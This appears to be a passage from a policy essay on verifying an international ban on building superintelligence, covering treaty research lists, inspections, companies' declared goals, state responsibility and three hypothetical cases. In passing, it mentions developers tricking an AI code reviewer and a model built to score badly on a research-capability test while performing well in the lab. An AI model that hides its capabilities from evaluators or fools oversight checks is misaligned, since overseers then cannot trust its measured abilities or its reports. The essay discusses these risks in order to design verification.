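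That is a reasonable answer about automated safety research, but it doesn't cover what human safety researchers may do. Articles VIII and IX don't exempt them. A general exemption would be easy to abuse, as Sweden's "protection" research showed. It would be safer to list interpretability and similar fields as permitted, and require researchers to report any result that greatly improves training.

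Companies would object that inspections expose their secrets. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's assessment partly by arguing that the evidence could give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He acknowledged that this argument also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, but it would apply to a treaty too. American and Chinese auditors would learn some of the methods that the treaty was meant to contain. Scher suggests having an AI review the code and report only violations, but notes that developers might trick it and that inspectors would need to know it had reviewed all the relevant code.

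Finally, a government can dismantle a centrifuge plant but can't make people forget an algorithm once it has spread. Scher agrees that algorithmic secrets are often small and hard to protect, and that guarding them would only delay a secret project. He relies instead on most people obeying the law, and guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. That estimate may be about right for companies, which need investors and customers, but a government that had decided to cheat would not be deterred by its own criminal law.

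### What a list could settle

A treaty could name some activities in advance, as Section T of the Iran deal did, and leave others to an interpreting body such as the Research Controls division.

| Research | Useful only for superintelligence? | Could a list settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient training method | No | Only if the list restricted every improvement; otherwise the body must judge how large the saving is |
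| Interpretability | No | Mostly, by permitting it; the body must judge results that also improve training |
| Narrow scientific model | No | Yes, for a model limited to one task; the body must judge broader systems |
| Agents that carry out AI research | Nearly, when they work on a more capable successor | In part, by naming that use; the body must judge how much people still direct the work |

A list would work best for the draft's restrictions on chips, because inspectors can measure a chip's speed and efficiency. It is much less reliable for ideas. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues said that "the more concrete your red line", the less it has to do with the danger. For example, if a rule capped a model's score on a particular test of AI research, a developer could build a model that did badly on the test but well in the laboratory. The interviewees were divided over red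 lines, but almost all favoured more transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their research.

Reports of that kind would give an interpreting body evidence for its decisions. To be fair to researchers, the body would need to publish its rulings and the reasons for them. But if it ruled that a particular method was too powerful to allow, everyone else would learn that the method worked. The IAEA does not have this problem when it counts uranium.

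## Should declared goals count as evidence of a bid?

Iran has always denied wanting a bomb, although some of its work was hard to explain any other way. Several AI companies, by contrast, have announced that they want to build superintelligence, although most of their work has ordinary commercial uses. A government that reads such an announcement still has to find out whether the company means it and whether its work amounts to an attempt.

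A stated goal is useful evidence, mainly because it helps governments decide where to look. But it is not enough by itself to show that a company is making a bid, because companies can easily adopt, reword or drop a goal.

### What the companies have announced

The plainest declaration comes from Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded in 2024. Its website described the company as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" but did not define the term, and the company has revealed little about its research. In July 2026 SSI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced an investment that would let SSI increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to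 unveil revolutionary language model* reported that some investors were thought to be pressing for a product and that a first language model might be close. SSI may therefore come to have ordinary customers even though it declared a single goal.

OpenAI has a more specific target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the plan in October 2025 and described a fully automated "legitimate AI researcher" (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said the system would work "under human supervision". The company added that rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better successors, was not necessarily an outcome it should pursue, but that progress towards a safe form of self-improvement was important to its mission. The new wording may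 reflect a change of plan or only a more careful description of the old one.

Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. It hired Alexandr Wang, who had co-written the sabotage proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* earlier that year, to lead its AI work. In a memo obtained by Fortune (2025), Mark Zuckerberg told staff that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that he would do what it took for Meta to lead. A month later, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, his public version, promised to bring personal superintelligence to everyone.

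By August 2026, Zuckerberg was illustrating the idea in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* with an assistant that monitors his sleep and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. In a far more serious passage about self-improving AI, he argues that any company that doesn't devote substantial computing power to it will fall behind. He therefore wants Meta and like-minded companies to build enough capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement, while reserving a large majority of that capacity for people's own goals.

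Microsoft came to the subject later because its contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence by itself and had capped the size of the models it could train (Fortune, November 2025). The two companies had thus privately agreed to a ban based on purpose and backed it with a measurable limit. After they lifted the restrictions, Microsoft formed a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman.

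Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, describes superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks. He says his team is instead building a "humanist" kind, which has limited autonomy and tends to specialise in particular fields. One of his examples is a diagnostic system that solved 85 per cent of a medical journal's difficult cases, compared with about 20 per cent for doctors.

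In a September 2025 speech, Eddie Wu, chief executive of China's Alibaba, set out a path to artificial superintelligence that runs from general intelligence to autonomous action and then to systems that improve themselves (TechNode, 2025). According to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he defined the goal as a system that surpasses human intelligence. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) called the speech the first serious promotion of superintelligence by a major Chinese technology company.

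A year later, Wu said that Alibaba's researchers had made "meaningful progress" on recursive self-improvement, which had been the last stage of his plan. He also announced a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, two to four times the size of the company's largest (The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres*). He was speaking at Alibaba's annual cloud conference, where the company also introduced a new chip, so he had a commercial reason to sound ambitious.

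### What the announcements show

A rule that relied on the word "superintelligence" would cover the wrong projects, such as Suleyman's medical system, which is narrow, and Zuckerberg's baking assistant. It could also miss OpenAI's automated researcher, because a company can describe that goal without using the word. A system that designs its own successors is much closer to what supporters of a ban fear. The US government has made the word even less useful by telling its agencies to use it for AI in general.

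A company may be sincere when it says it hopes to build a "safe", "humanist" or "personal" superintelligence, but the adjective does little to clear it of making a bid. The NPT bans even a nuclear explosive meant for digging canals, and MIRI's draft treats superintelligence the same way, on the theory that nobody yet knows how to make one safe. Under such a rule, a company that promised a safe superintelligence would be admitting to the forbidden aim. Suleyman could at least argue that "humanist" describes a different and more limited technology.

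The purpose reading of Article II offers a better way to use these statements, because an announcement is the kind of fact Foster thought would "tend to show" non-compliance. But he meant the purpose of "a particular activity", whereas a mission statement covers a whole company. If a company's mission determined the purpose of everything it did, a bug fix at Safe Superintelligence would be part of a bid. A single activity may also have more than one purpose, since Alibaba may train a model both to sell cloud services and as a step towards superintelligence.

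The most useful documents connect a goal to particular work, with a budget and a date, as Iran's reported plan for five warheads did. OpenAI's target does this better than Safe Superintelligence's slogan because it has a deadline and an intermediate goal, an automated "research intern". OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached that intermediate goal. Its announcement is therefore better evidence of an actual programme, although it is more modest than the slogan. That programme, however, is to build an automated researcher, and governments would need to know what OpenAI meant the researcher to produce.

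Courts tend to give weight to admissions because people seldom invent facts that could harm them. But announcing that it is building superintelligence currently does a company little harm and may bring in money and staff. Globes reported that Sutskever had raised $7 billion, though his company had not yet publicly released a product. Announcements can also leave out a company's ordinary business. PPC Land found no mention of advertising in the 6,542 words of Zuckerberg's 2026 essay, though advertising was bringing Meta $59.36 billion a quarter and paying for the computing power he described.

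A treaty that punished bids would change these incentives. Announcing the goal would be much more credible because it would put the company at risk, but hardly any company would do it. Lawyers would remove the goal from company websites, and the research might continue unchanged. A rule based on declared goals would then favor companies that kept quiet about their goals over those that stated them openly.

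Counting declared goals as evidence of a bid would also deprive governments of a lot of information. OpenAI published figures on how far agents had taken over its research, and reported that by mid-August they were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for each human workday. It argued that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement. Companies would be unlikely to volunteer such figures if governments could use them as evidence against them.

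To avoid this, a treaty could require all large developers to tell inspectors, in confidence, what each major training run is for and what they plan to build next. Developers would face penalties for false or missing answers, while an ambitious answer would lead only to closer inspection. Inspectors could then compare a developer's answers over time, as the IAEA did when Iran changed its account of multipoint initiation. Statements that developers made before the treaty could help inspectors choose their first questions, but treating them as violations would be unfair.

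### Acton's objection

Foster's testimony named two conditions, safeguards and peaceful intentions. Inspectors can check the first. In a 2008 discussion of the testimony on Arms Control Wonk, James Acton described peaceful intent as "impossible to determine in practice", which goes further than doubting public statements.

His argument is stronger for AI companies, because their goals can change faster than their equipment. Microsoft went from a contractual ban on seeking general intelligence to having a superintelligence team without having to replace any chips. A company may also have several goals at once, since its founder may want superintelligence while its investors want a product and its safety researchers want a slower pace.

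The usual reply is that one can infer purpose from conduct. *What's Intent Got to Do with It?* (Jonas and Braunstein, 2018) quotes a version of this argument from the lawyer Eldon Greenberg, who would presume that a nuclear activity has a weapons purpose if it poses great risks, has no reasonable civilian justification and might escape effective safeguards. This test doesn't require a confession, and it puts the burden of explanation on the state that chose the activity.

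Criminal courts make similar inferences about attempts. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, an attempt requires a "substantial step" that strongly corroborates the person's criminal purpose. Neither wanting to rob a bank nor owning a car suitable for a getaway is attempted robbery. International courts can also infer intent, but their standard is stricter. In a 2015 genocide case between Croatia and Serbia, the International Court of Justice held that a pattern of conduct proves intent only if no other inference is reasonable.

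None of the companies above would clearly fail Greenberg's test. Their largest projects may be very risky, and no inspectorate exists to supervise them, but selling the resulting models is a reasonable civilian justification. The presumption would be stronger if a company trained a powerful model that it didn't mean to sell, used it mainly to design a successor and hid this from inspectors. Zuckerberg said the most dangerous scenario would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them to themselves. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since Meta plans to distribute its models widely.

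A company can also have an innocent reason for keeping a model back. In August 2026, after finding signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI confined work on it to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2 per cent. But researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. An inspector who watched only Astra would have seen a sharp slowdown, though total activity had hardly changed. A company's purpose is easier to infer from how it divides all its computing power than from what it does with one model.

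Acton is right that such evidence will often fail to settle the matter. The international court's strict standard seems appropriate where a finding could lead to sanctions or force, and his objection is strongest there. But it is a weaker reason to ignore purpose altogether, because inspectors must still choose which companies to visit first. A declared plan to automate AI research is a sensible reason to choose one, since a mistaken visit only takes some of an innocent company's time.

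### Whose purpose counts?

A treaty binds states, but most of these announcements came from companies. Under the general rules of state responsibility, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, if it exercises governmental authority, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Owning shares in a company or regulating it is not normally enough.

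The International Court of Justice applied the rule on adoption to Iran in 1980. It did not treat the militants' original seizure of the US embassy in Tehran as an act of the Iranian state, but held that their conduct became Iran's once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities had endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. Adoption requires more than approval, so a president who praises his country's AI companies has probably not adopted their projects. He would come much closer by announcing that a particular company was building superintelligence for the nation.

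Rival governments may not draw this distinction carefully. In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg supports export controls to slow foreign laboratories and wants American companies to give their government unfinished versions of new models. A Chinese official could read this as part of a national bid for advantage. But under the legal rules, a government does not direct a company merely by receiving its model. An American official could make the same mistake about Wu's speech by assuming that Alibaba was announcing Chinese policy.

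A duty to prevent avoids much of this problem, because it makes a state responsible for its own failure to act. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had failed in its duty to prevent it. The duty required Serbia to use all means reasonably available to it, and Serbia had not tried. MIRI's draft similarly requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence.

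A government can hardly claim ignorance of a goal that a company has published on its website. Even if the announcement does little to prove that the company is making a bid, it is good evidence that the government had reason to ask whether it was.

In the Serbian case the court held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually occurs. By analogy, a government might argue that it would breach a duty to prevent superintelligence only once somebody had built one. A treaty should therefore require specific earlier acts, such as licensing large developers and stopping unapproved runs, so that a government is in breach as soon as it fails to carry them out. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is a useful precedent, because it makes states internationally responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those activities.

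### Three hypothetical cases

The following examples use imaginary companies and assume that a treaty is in force with MIRI's limits of 10^24 FLOP for a training run and 16 H100-equivalents for an undeclared cluster.

In case A, a company announces that it will build superintelligence by 2030. It owns 12 H100s, and its largest run has used 10^21 FLOP, which takes those chips about two and a half days. On these facts, case A is an ambition and not yet a bid, because the company has taken no substantial step. The draft's ban on seeking to develop superintelligence might already cover the company if read literally, but it would be absurd to impose sanctions on a country because of a start-up's stated ambition. Inspectors should still visit, because a small team can discover a training method that greatly reduces the computation others need. If they found restricted research, that research would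 be the violation, and the announcement would help to show that it was deliberate.

In case B, a company has announced nothing, but an intelligence agency finds 20,000 H100s in a building that no one declared. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips could reach the treaty's limit in about 35 hours. This is a serious violation whatever the company intended. Greenberg's presumption applies because the risk is great, inspectors have had no access and the owner has offered no civilian justification. The company's silence about superintelligence is almost no evidence in its favour.

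The project may still not be a bid. The owner might be running existing models for an army, or hiding smuggled chips from customs. Inspectors should demand the training records, code and staff plans, and other governments should treat a refusal as strong evidence against the owner. If the records showed a series of increasingly capable general-purpose models, each helping to develop the next, it would be reasonable to call the project a bid. The chips alone would draw about 14 megawatts, so the country's government would also have trouble explaining why it hadn't noticed them.

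In case C, a company lets inspectors see everything and publishes its plan to use each model to help design the next until one is superintelligent. It has 20,000 H100s at a declared site, keeps each run below the limit and waits for approval. Its stated purpose and its conduct support each other, so case C is a bid, and a clearer one than case B before anyone has examined the records. Openness doesn't change that, just as safeguards alone did not make an activity lawful in Foster's view.

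The company's openness should change the response, though. Inspectors can stop the company by refusing its next run, so other governments have no good reason to threaten the country where it works. That country's government would do its duty by ordering the company to abandon the plan, and would be knowingly permitting a bid if it let the plan continue. The declared goal would not be evidence of a bid if the company had said it would begin only after the parties changed the treaty, and had limited itself to permitted work in the meantime. It would then be arguing for a different rule, which a company should be free to do.
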